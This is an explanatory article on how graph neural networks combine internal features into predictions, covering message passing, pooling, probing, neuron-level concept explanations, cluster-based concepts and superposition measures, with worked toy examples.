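# How graph neural networks combine internal features into predictions

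## Graph neural networks and the question of how features become a prediction

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a prediction from it. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are connected by edges. The nodes might be the atoms of a molecule and the edges their bonds, or the nodes might be people in a social network and the edges their friendships. The prediction may concern a single node, such as whether a person will take up sailing, or the whole graph, such as whether a compound is toxic.

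Much of the appeal of graph neural networks (GNNs) in chemistry is their speed. A standard quantum-mechanical calculation for a molecule with nine atoms heavier than hydrogen takes around an hour on one processor core. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) trained GNNs that approximate this calculation about 300,000 times faster. For 11 of the 13 molecular properties tested, their error was within the margin chemists accept.

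A prediction of this kind comes with no explanation. Between input and output, the network holds only vectors (lists of numbers), though some of those numbers track properties a chemist would recognise, such as whether an atom is in a ring. A property represented this way is called a feature. Researchers can now find many features in trained GNNs. Determining which of them a network uses for a particular prediction is a separate problem, and determining how it combines them is a harder one.

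### From node vectors to a score

Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight published architectures were versions of one scheme, message passing, and *MINAR* (2026), a study of the inner workings of GNNs, still introduces the whole family that way. Every node v starts with a vector x(v) that holds whatever the data record about it; for an atom, that would include the element. In one round of message passing, each node collects a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and computes a new vector from the total and its old vector:

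m(v) = Σ M( x(v), x(w), e(v, w) ), summed over all neighbours w of v

new x(v) = U( x(v), m(v) )

Here e(v, w) describes the edge, for instance whether a bond is single or double. The network learns the functions M and U in training and applies the same two at every node. For example, suppose every node's vector starts as the number 1, M passes on the neighbour's number, and U keeps only the sum of the numbers it receives. After one round each node holds the number of its neighbours (its degree), and after two rounds it holds the sum of its neighbours' degrees. In general, after k rounds a node's vector can depend on anything up to k edges away, but nothing farther.

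Summing the messages loses information, and where the sum happens affects what the network can combine. In one 2015 design for molecules, the message was the neighbour's vector concatenated with the bond's vector. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the sum then runs over atoms and bonds separately, so the network cannot recover which atom came with which bond. A carbon with a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to a nitrogen receives the same first summed message as a carbon with the two bonds swapped. To use the pairing, a network has to compute it inside M, before the sum.

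After the last round, each node has its own vector, but a prediction about the whole graph needs a single vector. Pooling merges the node vectors into one by taking their sum, their mean or the maximum in each coordinate. None of these depends on the order in which the nodes are listed, which is essential because the atoms in a molecule have no inherent order. The readout then turns the pooled vector into the prediction. Gilmer and colleagues use "readout" for both operations, but it helps to distinguish them because pooling combines nodes, while the readout combines features. For example, Chemprop, a GNN for molecules, sums the atom vectors and then feeds the result to an ordinary neural network, according to *Making Graph Neural Networks Worth It for Low-Data Molecular Machine Learning* (2020). In classification tasks, the readout produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and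 a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

This design makes GNNs awkward to interpret because a feature has a location in the graph as well as a strength, and pooling discards the location. A neuron is one coordinate of an internal vector, and every node has its own copy of that coordinate, so in a molecule with 20 atoms, each neuron has 20 activation values. Suppose a graph has two nodes and two features. If each node has a different feature, the node vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If one node has both features and the other has neither, the vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both pairs sum to (1, 1). A readout after sum pooling can therefore detect that both features occur somewhere in the graph, but it can't detect that they occur at the same node unless an earlier round has already computed that combination and stored it in a separate neuron.

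### Four questions about one prediction

A researcher with a trained GNN may want to know which parts of the input mattered, which features are present inside the network, which of those features affect a given output, or how the network combines them. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

The question about the input is where the explanation of GNNs began. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, presented what they described as the first general method for explaining the predictions of any GNN. It takes one prediction and looks for a small subgraph S of the input from which the network still arrives at that prediction. The formal objective is the mutual information between the prediction Y and the subgraph,

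MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) does not change once training is over, so maximising the whole expression comes down to finding the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty in the output. A graph has exponentially many subgraphs, too many to try in turn. The method therefore gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, runs the network on the weighted graph, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty on their total so that the explanation stays small. Edges that end up with low weights drop out. A similar mask selects among the input attributes of the nodes (which that literature calls "node features", not to be confused with features inside the network).

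GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by up to 43.0% in explanation accuracy on synthetic graphs where the experimenters had planted motifs, small recurring subgraphs that determine the correct label. On real molecules, it picked out rings and nitro groups. The accuracy figure deserves some caution because it measures agreement with the planted motif, and a network may reach the right label in another way.

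Ying and colleagues knew that parts of an input can matter jointly. In their example, an edge is important only when another path closes a cycle with it, and no sum of separate contributions captures that. A mask can keep both the edge and the path, but it is still a set of weighted edges, and the weights don't show that the two had to occur together.

Masks of this kind also cover only the input. To find out what the internal vectors hold, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some property from those vectors while the network stays fixed. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, did this for ten chemical substructures, including aromatic rings and ketones. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, probes averaged 92.5 on one common architecture (GCN) and 79.9 on another (GIN), which is in theory the more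 expressive of the two. The most relevant result here is that, for certain properties, networks with random weights encoded as much information as trained ones. A network with random weights has learned no task, so a probe can detect information that plays no part in any learned computation.

Editing the input can strengthen a probe result. Akhondzadeh and colleagues replaced a functional group in each molecule with hydrogen and compared the network's vectors before and after. For the amide group, the differences pointed in nearly the same direction across molecules, which is decent evidence that the group's presence moves the vector in a consistent way. It remains open whether movement in that direction changes the output.

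To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, that a probe alone identifies what someone could decode from the vectors, and that it becomes evidence about mechanism once researchers use the direction it found to intervene. Their definition of "feature" requires causal relevance to behaviour, so by that standard much of what probes find is only a candidate feature.

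### The triangle and the hexagon

Even if interventions had identified every feature that affects the output, much of the explanation would still be missing, as a toy example shows.

A graph belongs to a certain class only if it contains a triangle and a hexagon (a ring of six nodes). A GNN has learned a feature for each: t = 1 if there is a triangle anywhere in the graph and 0 if not, and h = 1 or 0 in the same way for a hexagon. Its score for the class is

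ReLU(t + h − 1),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Now take another network with the same two features and the score 1 − ReLU(1 − t − h). That one implements "triangle or hexagon".

| The graph contains | t | h | Score under "and" | Score under "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a triangle only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a hexagon only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
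| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two networks use the same features. Probes would find t and h in both, and in each network both features affect the score on some graphs. Someone who knows only that a network uses triangles and hexagons cannot predict its output for a graph with a triangle but no hexagon.

Ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component to see how the output changes, works better, but only if the test cases are chosen carefully. On a graph with both motifs, zeroing t reduces the "and" score from 1 to 0. The "or" score stays at 1 when either t or h is zeroed alone, and falls to 0 when both are zeroed together. A researcher who ablated only one feature at a time on that graph would wrongly conclude that the "or" network uses neither. On a graph with only a triangle, zeroing t changes the "or" score but not the "and" score. The features that affect an output therefore vary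 from graph to graph even though the rule stays the same, so finding the rule requires comparing several cases. There is also no obvious way to divide the "and" score of 1 between the two motifs, since neither produces any of it alone.

The choice of motifs matters in real experiments because plain message passing cannot count some of them. For example, a graph of two separate triangles and a graph of one hexagon each have six nodes, and every node has two neighbours. If all nodes start with the same vector, every node in both graphs receives the same messages in every round, so the vectors stay identical and pooling gives the same result for both graphs. *Boosting the Cycle Counting Power of Graph Neural Networks with I²-GNNs* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses the general form of this argument, with two rings of length L and one of length 2L, to show that plain message passing cannot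 count cycles of any length. *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020) proves more broadly that such networks cannot count the induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. An induced copy has no extra edges among its nodes.

The toy example therefore takes t and h as given. In practice, either the node inputs would have to distinguish nodes from one another, as the elements of atoms sometimes do, or the architecture would have to. The I²-GNN of Huang and colleagues uses the architecture. It marks each pair of neighbouring nodes in turn with identifiers, and it can count cycles of three to six nodes.

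Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, ran a real experiment with nearly the same logic. Their Grid-House dataset has 2,000 graphs, each made by attaching a 3×3 grid, a "house" (a square with a triangle on top), or both to a random background graph. Only graphs with both count as positive. All the networks they trained classified more than 90% of the test graphs correctly, and the best, a GIN, reached 100%.

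The probes suggest that this GIN may count squares rather than detect the grid and the house separately. In all layers and all architectures, the number of squares was the property that the probes recovered best. A grid contains four squares, a house contains one and the background contains none, so a graph with five squares contains both motifs. If s is the number of squares, ReLU(s − 4) is 0 for a house, 0 for a grid and 1 for the two together. These scores match the "and" column of the table, but computing them takes only one feature and a threshold, whereas the natural description, "grid and house", has two features and a conjunction.

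The probes do not establish that the GIN counts squares. A probe shows only that a number is readable, and at one layer the number of triangles was readable too, although the task does not require it. Plain message passing has also been proven unable to count cycles. The proof covers all possible graphs, so the network could still succeed on this narrow collection, but unless the node inputs help, it must rely on some quantity that merely correlates with the number of squares in these graphs. One candidate is the number of edges minus the number of nodes. If the background is a tree and each motif is attached to it by one edge, this difference is 1 with a house, 3 with a grid and 5 with both. The network could compute it by using one round of message passing to get each node's degree and then summing over the nodes. A probe for squares would probably also succeed on a network that worked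 this way, because the two numbers rise together. At least three rules therefore fit every label in the dataset, and the probes do not show which one the network follows.

### Features first, then circuits

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at the AI company Anthropic studies language models in two steps. The team first identifies the features that a model computes with, then describes the circuits through which those features interact to produce an output. A circuit is a small set of connected network components that is said to carry out a given behaviour. Features are hard to find partly because of superposition, the tendency of networks to store several features in shared directions, so that single neurons respond to unrelated things.

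It is not yet clear how well the programme carries over to GNNs. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers, the architecture behind language models, among the field's open problems. *MINAR* is one recent attempt to look for circuits in GNNs. Circuits and GNNExplainer's outputs are both called subgraphs, but a circuit is part of the network's graph of computations, while GNNExplainer returns part of the molecule.

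Claims about circuits can be tested for necessity and sufficiency. A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if the network fails without it, and sufficient if the network works with that set alone. In the "and" network, each of the two features is necessary for a positive score and neither is sufficient. In the "or" network, each is sufficient and, on a graph with both motifs, neither is necessary. The two tests therefore distinguish the "and" rule from the "or" rule, which the list of features could not do. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit in a trained network is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

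An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes, however plausible it seems to a person. One very plausible explanation of the GIN is that it labels a graph positive when the graph contains both a grid and a house, and this rule gets every label in the dataset right. A graph with two grids and no house would test this explanation. That graph has eight squares, so a network that counts squares will label it positive, while a network that checks for both motifs will not.

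## What single neurons detect and how the output layer weighs them

The most direct way to explain a GNN's decision from the inside is to name what each neuron in the last layer before pooling detects, then read the weight that connects it to each class. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, did this for networks trained on four datasets. As far as they knew, nobody had analysed GNNs neuron by neuron before.

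### Naming a neuron

The naming step adapts a search that Mu and Andreas published in 2020 for vision and language models. It starts from a vocabulary of base concepts, which are yes-or-no tests on a node, such as "is an oxygen", "has a nitrogen neighbour" or "has exactly three neighbours". Xuanyuan and colleagues wrote a separate vocabulary for each dataset. The one for small molecules has just under 30 entries. The ones for social networks contain only tests on numbers of neighbours, because the nodes have no types.

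A threshold on a neuron's activation divides the nodes into active and inactive ones. The search looks for the concept whose own division of the nodes agrees best with the neuron's. If A is the set of active nodes in a graph and C the set of nodes that pass the test, the score is

score = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C| × (activation inside C) / (activation in the whole graph).

The first factor is 1 when the two sets coincide and 0 when they share no node. The second lowers the score of a concept that misses much of the neuron's signal. The method averages the score over all training graphs, tries several thresholds for each neuron, and keeps the best one. (The minus signs in the published equations are inconsistent. This form fits the reported scores, which run from 0 to 1.)

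For example, suppose a fragment of five atoms has a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens and a carbon, which is bonded to a second carbon. A neuron has activation 4 at each oxygen, 2 at the nitrogen and 0 at the carbons. With a threshold of 3, only the oxygens are active. "Has a nitrogen neighbour" covers the oxygens and the first carbon, so it scores 2/3 × 8/10, or about 0.53. Adding "and is not a carbon" raises the score to 0.8. "Is an oxygen or a nitrogen" scores 1, because with a threshold of 1 it matches the active nodes exactly. A chemist would probably have called this neuron a detector of the nitro group (NO₂). Choosing between the two names requires testing the neuron on other molecules. If it is inactive at a nitrogen that has no oxygens around it, "oxygen or nitrogen" scores lower.

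Formulas like these combine base concepts with "and", "or" and "not". There are too many to try them all, since 28 base concepts and their negations already give about 700,000 formulas of three terms. The method therefore uses beam search. It scores each term on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of those by every other term, with "and" and with "or", keeps the best ten again, and repeats this up to a fixed length.

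Beam search can miss the best formula if the parts of that formula score badly on their own. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that always finds the best formula, and showed that 10 to 40% of earlier beam-search explanations were not optimal when concepts overlapped. They tested only image models, but overlap is normal in molecules too, where one atom can be an oxygen, have a nitrogen neighbour and have only one bond. The fixed vocabulary also limits these explanations. For images, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) eases this limit by using a model instead of people to annotate concepts, so users can add new ones.

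### Reading the weights

All four networks had about the simplest readout possible. Each node ended up with 64 neurons, and after sum pooling one linear layer turned the 64 sums into two logits. If n(k) is the sum for neuron k, and w(k, c) is its weight to class c, then

logit(c) = b(c) + Σ w(k, c) · n(k), summed over all neurons k,

where b(c) is a constant. This is the network's actual computation, with no approximation, so each logit really is a sum with one term per neuron. Since n(k) is itself a sum over nodes, every term also splits into one share per node, and Xuanyuan and colleagues use these shares to colour the nodes in their pictures.

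The explanation for a class lists the neurons with a positive weight to it, each with its best-matching concept. It also gives two measures of a neuron's importance. The absolute contribution is the weight w(k, c) from neuron k to class c. It ignores how active the neuron is, so a neuron with a large absolute contribution can add nothing to the logit of a particular molecule. The entropy score, computed for one graph at a time, is the neuron's final value in a mask learned to make the class as likely as possible. This mask is like GNNExplainer's, but it covers neurons instead of edges.

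Both measures look at one class at a time, which is a problem when there are two classes. The probability of the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(logit(2) − logit(1))), so it depends only on the difference logit(1) − logit(2). Neuron k adds (w(k, 1) − w(k, 2)) · n(k) to that difference. Here is an invented network with three neurons and no constants, which sorts graphs of actors into action and romance. Each neuron has a pooled value of 1.

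| Neuron | Weight to action | Weight to romance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.9 | +0.1 |
| Q | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| R | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Logits and gap | 3.3 | 3.1 | +0.2 |

The network gives action a probability of 55% and chooses it. P has by far the largest absolute contribution to action, but without P the gap between the action and romance scores would still be +0.1, and the network would still choose action. Without Q the gap would be −0.4, and the network would choose romance. R has a positive weight to action, so it would appear in the list of neurons that explain action, even though it pushes the decision towards romance. Adding 10 to both of a neuron's weights would greatly change its absolute contributions without changing any prediction.

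The entropy score gives the correct direction for each neuron in this example, since increasing P or Q makes action more likely and increasing R makes it less likely. But the published objective doesn't penalise the size of the mask, so if the optimisation ran to its end, P and Q would both finish at 1 and R at 0. The score would then show the direction of each neuron's effect but not its strength.

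For their statistics, Xuanyuan and colleagues used a third measure called importance, which is the variance of a neuron's contributions across the logits, averaged over all graphs. With two logits, this is a quarter of the squared contribution to the gap. Q gets 0.09, R gets 0.0625 and P gets 0.0025. This is the desired order, but squaring removes the direction of each contribution.

In trained networks, too, features with large attribution values can lower the prediction. *Where Black-box Drug-Target Interaction Prediction Models Look* (2026) examines a model that predicts interactions between drugs and proteins and has 128 internal dimensions for each. On one dataset, four of the five attribution methods gave the drug dimensions larger values on average than the protein dimensions. Zeroing all the protein dimensions lowered the prediction, while zeroing all the drug dimensions raised it.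 Looking only at the size of the values could therefore suggest that the drug dimensions were the main support for the prediction, although their net effect was to lower it.

### Nitro groups, threads and film casts

Xuanyuan and colleagues trained GINs on three of their datasets: MUTAG (molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations), PROTEINS, and IMDB-Binary (networks of actors, labelled by genre). For Reddit-Binary (discussion threads, with users as nodes), they chose a GCN because it trained more stably on large graphs. The networks all had three layers except the PROTEINS one, which had two according to the paper's appendix.

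In the MUTAG network, neuron 50 detects NO₂ and neuron 0 detects carbon rings, both of which chemists associate with mutagenicity. The ring neurons typically had much larger absolute contributions than the NO₂ neurons. Other neurons count against mutagenicity, which earlier explanations had not shown. One of them, neuron 22, responds to anything outside carbon rings and NO₂ groups.

The name "carbon ring detector" may overstate what neuron 0 detects. No base concept for MUTAG refers to a ring, so the neuron's formula can only describe ring atoms through their types and neighbours, and plain message passing has trouble recognising rings. The MUTAG compounds are aromatic or heteroaromatic, so they all contain rings. In such molecules, a neuron that responded to any carbon with two carbon neighbours would activate on much the same atoms as a true ring detector. The two would differ on a molecule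 with a long carbon chain.

In the Reddit network, neuron 51 detects a few users who each reply to many others, and it favours the question-and-answer class. Neuron 46 detects users more than one step away from any busy user, and it counts against the discussion class. This is surprising because long chains of comments seem typical of discussions. The proposed explanation is that the same few people tend to write the comments in a discussion, so even a long chain produces only a few nodes, because each node represents a user rather than a comment.

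IMDB-Binary gave the cleanest matches, with many neurons scoring a perfect 1, but it also shows how much the neurons' names can leave out. Neuron 21 fires at actors with at most 7 neighbours and strongly favours action, while neuron 12 fires at actors with at most 5 and strongly favours romance. Suppose each neuron counted the actors it fires at, and each count moved the gap by the same amount in opposite directions. Actors with 5 or fewer neighbours would cancel out, leaving the number of actors with 6 or 7. Together, the two neurons would then detect communities of a particular size, which is in neither neuron's name. The real activations and weights are surely less tidy, but Xuanyuan and colleagues also suspect that the network separates the genres by subtle differences in community size.

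Some neurons match a concept well but hardly affect the output. Others are like P in the table. For example, several IMDB neurons detect an actor with many neighbours and have positive weights to both genres. Pruning such neurons may not hurt the network's accuracy, but the paper does not test this.

Redundancy is a bigger problem for anyone reading the weights one by one. At least three MUTAG neurons act roughly as NO₂ detectors, with slightly different formulas, so any single weight understates a nitro group's effect on the prediction. As with the "or" network, redundancy also makes ablating one neuron at a time unreliable, and Xuanyuan and colleagues found this kind of ablation to be a poor measure of importance.

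### How good the names are

Xuanyuan and colleagues define a neuron's interpretability as the score of its best concept. To see whether interpretable neurons are more important, they trained ten models per dataset on different splits of the data. On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, most neurons scored around 0.5, and so did the most important ones. They judged 0.5 good enough in practice, which seems generous, because a concept gets that score if it covers every node where the neuron fires and equally many where it doesn't.

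A neuron with a score of 1 fires at exactly the nodes its concept covers, but the readout sums the activations, which can vary greatly among the nodes above the threshold. For example, a neuron that perfectly matches "at most 7 neighbours" could respond ten times as strongly at an actor with one neighbour as at an actor with seven. The concept alone is therefore not enough to calculate the neuron's contribution.

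They also measured how closely a neuron's pooled value correlates with the network's loss on each graph. This correlation was stronger for more interpretable neurons on MUTAG, and slightly stronger for them on Reddit-Binary. But they used the absolute value of the correlation, so a neuron that is active when the network is wrong scores as highly as one that is active when the network is right.

In an experiment with training runs of 1 to 400 epochs (passes through the training data), longer training made neurons harder to interpret. MUTAG models trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy, but their neurons differed significantly in interpretability. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved over the first 50 epochs with little loss of interpretability. Interpretability later fell sharply while accuracy barely changed. In networks with ten layers, the average interpretability score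 also declined from layer to layer.

Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and for the deep networks a link with over-smoothing, in which many rounds of message passing make all the node vectors alike. Scores may instead fall because the vocabulary is too limited to describe what the neurons detect. It covers a node and others at most two steps away, while a neuron in the tenth layer can depend on nodes ten steps away. Longer training could have a similar effect if it produces precise features that the vocabulary lacks. An experiment with a richer vocabulary could separate the two explanations.

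### Where a list of weighted neurons stops

The constants b(c) can change the rule a network computes, even when the named neurons and their weights stay the same. In the triangle-and-hexagon example, suppose that two final-layer neurons have pooled values t and h, and that each adds its value to the gap. If the constants add −1.5, the network computes "and", choosing the class only when both motifs are present. If they add −0.5, it computes "or", because one motif is enough.

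Some rules can't be expressed with any choice of weights and constants. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, study a synthetic dataset in which a graph is positive if it contains exactly two of three motifs (a house, a grid and a wheel). If the final layer had one neuron per motif, with value 1 if the motif is present and 0 if not, all three motifs would need a positive weight in the gap, because adding a second motif has to turn a negative graph positive. Adding the third motif would then raise the gap further, but a graph with all three is supposed to be negative. The GNN that Lu and colleagues trained classified every graph correctly, so it must do something other than add up one term per motif. They criticize the neuron method for relying on predefined rule templates and for mainly summarizing which concept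 goes with which neuron.

With a single linear layer after pooling, any combination of features beyond a weighted sum has to happen during message passing. The NO₂ detector already combines a nitrogen with two oxygens, but its name doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce that combination. *MINAR* addresses this by scoring the connections between neurons in successive layers. If the readout has a hidden layer, a neuron no longer has one fixed weight to each class, because its effect depends on the other neurons' activations. Xuanyuan and colleagues give their rule for selecting neurons only for the single-layer case.

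In *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024) search every hidden layer for sets of neurons that fire together at a node, mostly in graphs to which the network gives the same label. They then describe those nodes with readable graph patterns. This method can find features that no single neuron represents. But it counts any activation above zero as part of the path to the decision, so it would include neuron P in the table, which contributes almost nothing.

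Another option is to choose the concepts before training. In *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026) train each final dimension to match a chosen substructure and put a sparse linear layer on top, so its weights apply to known concepts. In materials science, *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) uses concept whitening, a related technique, to align internal directions with chosen concepts. Neither approach helps with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

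### Clusters in place of neurons

Naming neurons one by one assumes that a neuron is the right unit, but Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) write in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* that internal channels rarely align with human concepts. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this assumption by using the whole activation vector of every node in the last message-passing layer. It sorts these vectors into k clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, and treats each cluster as a concept. To interpret a cluster, the user looks at the nodes closest to its centre, drawn with their surroundings out to n steps. The user doesn't need to write a vocabulary of concepts in advance, but has to choose k and n and interpret the pictures.

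They tested the clusters by training a decision tree to predict the label from the cluster alone, and called its accuracy completeness. One test graph, BA-Shapes, has 80 five-node "houses" attached to a random background, and the task is to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as background. Completeness was 0.810 with 5 clusters and 0.964 with 10, about the same as the GNN's accuracy of 0.956. The ten clusters also separated house nodes by whether the edge to the background was on their side of the house or the far side, a distinction that a search over hand-written concepts would have found only if someone had thought to include it.

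Molecules were harder. On Mutagenicity, whose molecules are labelled in the same way as MUTAG's, completeness was 0.713 against a model accuracy of 0.869. Magister and colleagues conclude that they had used too few clusters. The clusters were also mixed, since turning one member's neighbourhood into another's took about seven edits on average. On Reddit-Binary, completeness was 0.967, higher than the GNN's accuracy of 0.899. But as with a probe, high completeness shows only that the clusters contain the relevant information, and the tree may combine them differently from the network.

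Magister and colleagues measure how much a concept contributes to a class by counting how many of the class's nodes fall into the concept's cluster. This count ignores the readout, so a cluster of ordinary background nodes can rank highest just because there are so many of them.

For a network with sum pooling and a linear readout, the output weights could be used to measure each cluster's contribution to a prediction in logits. Each node adds to the difference between two classes' logits by the dot product of its activation vector and the difference between the classes' weight vectors. A cluster's contribution on a given graph is the number of its nodes in that graph times the average of this product over those nodes. The contributions of all the clusters, plus the difference in bias terms, add up exactly to the difference in logits. This method would work even when a concept is spread over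 several neurons, but it would still treat the prediction as a sum of separate terms.

Later work in this line has focused more on what the clusters describe than on how they combine. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026) adds concepts for subgraphs and whole graphs, which GCExplainer had left to future work. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) extracts concepts after every layer, so a user can follow a small pattern as it grows into a larger one. Both use networks with purpose-built layers.

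## Features that share directions inside the network

Features may overlap inside node vectors, whether a researcher studies single neurons or clusters of those vectors. A feature usually corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of values across the neurons. A node's vector is then roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. If a feature has a neuron to itself, its direction runs along one coordinate. In superposition, several features share directions, so the presence of one looks partly like the presence of another.

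### Why networks share directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were often present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

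Two features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, but they cancel when both are present. Suppose feature a adds 1 to a neuron's value x and feature b subtracts 1. If only one of them is present, ReLU(x) recovers a and ReLU(−x) recovers b. If both are present, x is 0 and neither can be recovered. This hardly matters for features that almost never occur together, but with a rule like "triangle and hexagon", the label depends on whether both are present. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved upper and lower bounds on the recovery error in similar models, and the bounds are tight when features are very rare.

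Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" only when there are more features than dimensions. A neuron can respond to several features even when there are enough dimensions for all of them. For example, two features at right angles don't overlap, but if each lies diagonally between two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) both warn against confusing this with superposition. Pertl and colleagues, who studied superposition in GNNs, use the word more loosely for any sharing of directions. One of their main experiments looks for four features in a layer of 16 neurons, which is more than enough for each feature to have its own direction.

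Message passing adds to the pressure on features to share directions, because each round merges the neighbours' vectors into one vector of fixed width. In a binary tree, the root has two nodes one step below it and 16 nodes four steps below, but its vector stays the same width. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, built a task in which the root had to collect information from all the leaves. With leaves four steps away, a GCN reached only 70% accuracy on its training data. At five steps, none of the four architectures they tested could fit the training data perfectly.

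Ordinary tasks may be much less demanding. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) argue in *Position* that the information relevant to a label often lies within a few steps of a node, and they found that designs meant to relieve the bottleneck brought no significant gains. No one has shown that the bottleneck causes features to share directions, though Pertl and colleagues expect a connection and leave it to future work.

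### Measuring the overlap

Pertl and colleagues' study, a 2025 preprint published in workshop proceedings in 2026, is to their knowledge the first systematic study of superposition in GNNs. They find feature directions in two ways. For a property such as "this node is in a triangle", they train a linear probe, which computes a score w · z + b from a vector z, and use w, scaled to length 1, as the direction. For a class of graphs, they average the pooled vectors of all held-out graphs that belong only to that class, and call this average the class's centroid.

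Both methods leave out features that the network has not learned. A probe counts if it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one at least 60% of the time. This is a low threshold, since guessing gives 50%, so some of the resulting directions may be noisy.

The next step is to count how many dimensions the directions really occupy. Stacking them as the rows of a matrix gives a set of singular values σ(i), which measure how far the directions spread along each of several perpendicular axes. With p(i) = σ(i) / Σ σ, the effective rank is

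EffRank = exp( −Σ p(i) · log p(i) ).

The effective rank equals n if the directions spread evenly over n axes. The superposition index (SI) is the average number of features per axis in use, calculated by dividing the number of features by the effective rank.

The Welch-normalized overlap (WNO) compares the directions with the best possible arrangement. Let c be the average squared cosine over all pairs of k features, and d the effective rank rounded up. (Pertl and colleagues first project the directions onto their d main axes.) Random directions in d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d. A theorem by Welch says that the average can't be lower than m = (k − d) / (d(k − 1)), or 0 if k is at most d. Then

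WNO = (c − m) / (1/d − m),

which is 0 for the best arrangement and 1 for a random one. For four features, the measures work out as follows:

| Directions of the four features | Effective rank | SI | WNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| all perpendicular | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| two perpendicular pairs, with a cosine of 0.95 within each pair | 2.99 | 1.34 | 0.93 |
| two perpendicular pairs, identical within each pair | 2 | 2 | 0 |
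| all identical | 1 | 4 | undefined |

The third row has a WNO of 0, even though the members of each pair are indistinguishable, because no arrangement of four directions in two dimensions has a lower average squared cosine. Tilting the members of each pair slightly apart raises the effective rank above 2, so d becomes 3, and the WNO jumps because three dimensions would allow a much better arrangement. A low WNO is therefore reassuring only if the SI is also low.

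The SI has a weakness too. Because it is an average, it can be almost the same for different arrangements of features. Four features, of which two coincide and two are independent, have an SI of 1.35, close to the value in the second row. Elhage and colleagues also defined a measure for individual features, which *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) builds on. For directions of length 1, this measure is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared cosines with all features, including itself. In the example, the two coinciding features would get half a dimension each, and the independent ones a whole dimension each.

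### More width, less overlap, with an interruption

The PAIRWISE dataset consists of chains of 20 nodes. Each node is either blank or has one of 16 types, and a graph belongs to class t if two neighbouring nodes both have type t. Pertl and colleagues trained GCNs, GINs and GATs, the last of which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. They kept the first layer at 16 neurons and varied the width of the second. They trained each version from 16 random starting points, or seeds.

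Before pooling, they probed for two features, "this node has type t" and "this node has a neighbour of type t". A graph is in class t when both are true of the same node, so the network has to combine the two features before pooling discards their locations. After pooling, they used the class centroids.

As the second layer got wider, the overlap fell, rose again near a width of 16, and then kept falling. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to two competing effects of extra width. At first, extra width mostly gives existing features more room. Around 16, the network also forms features it had not learned before, which increases the overlap. Once all of these have formed, more width only spreads them out. The rise typically came where the number of learned features stopped growing, which supports this explanation. But because the learned features change with width, SI and WNO describe a different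 set of features at each width, which could account for some of the rise.

In wide networks, the class centroids came close to the best possible arrangement, while the node-level directions often stayed about as crowded as random ones. Pertl and colleagues conclude that the later stages largely resolve the overlap. That seems plausible, but they compare centroids for 16 classes with probe directions for 32 simpler properties, and a layer with fewer than 32 dimensions cannot give each property an independent direction.

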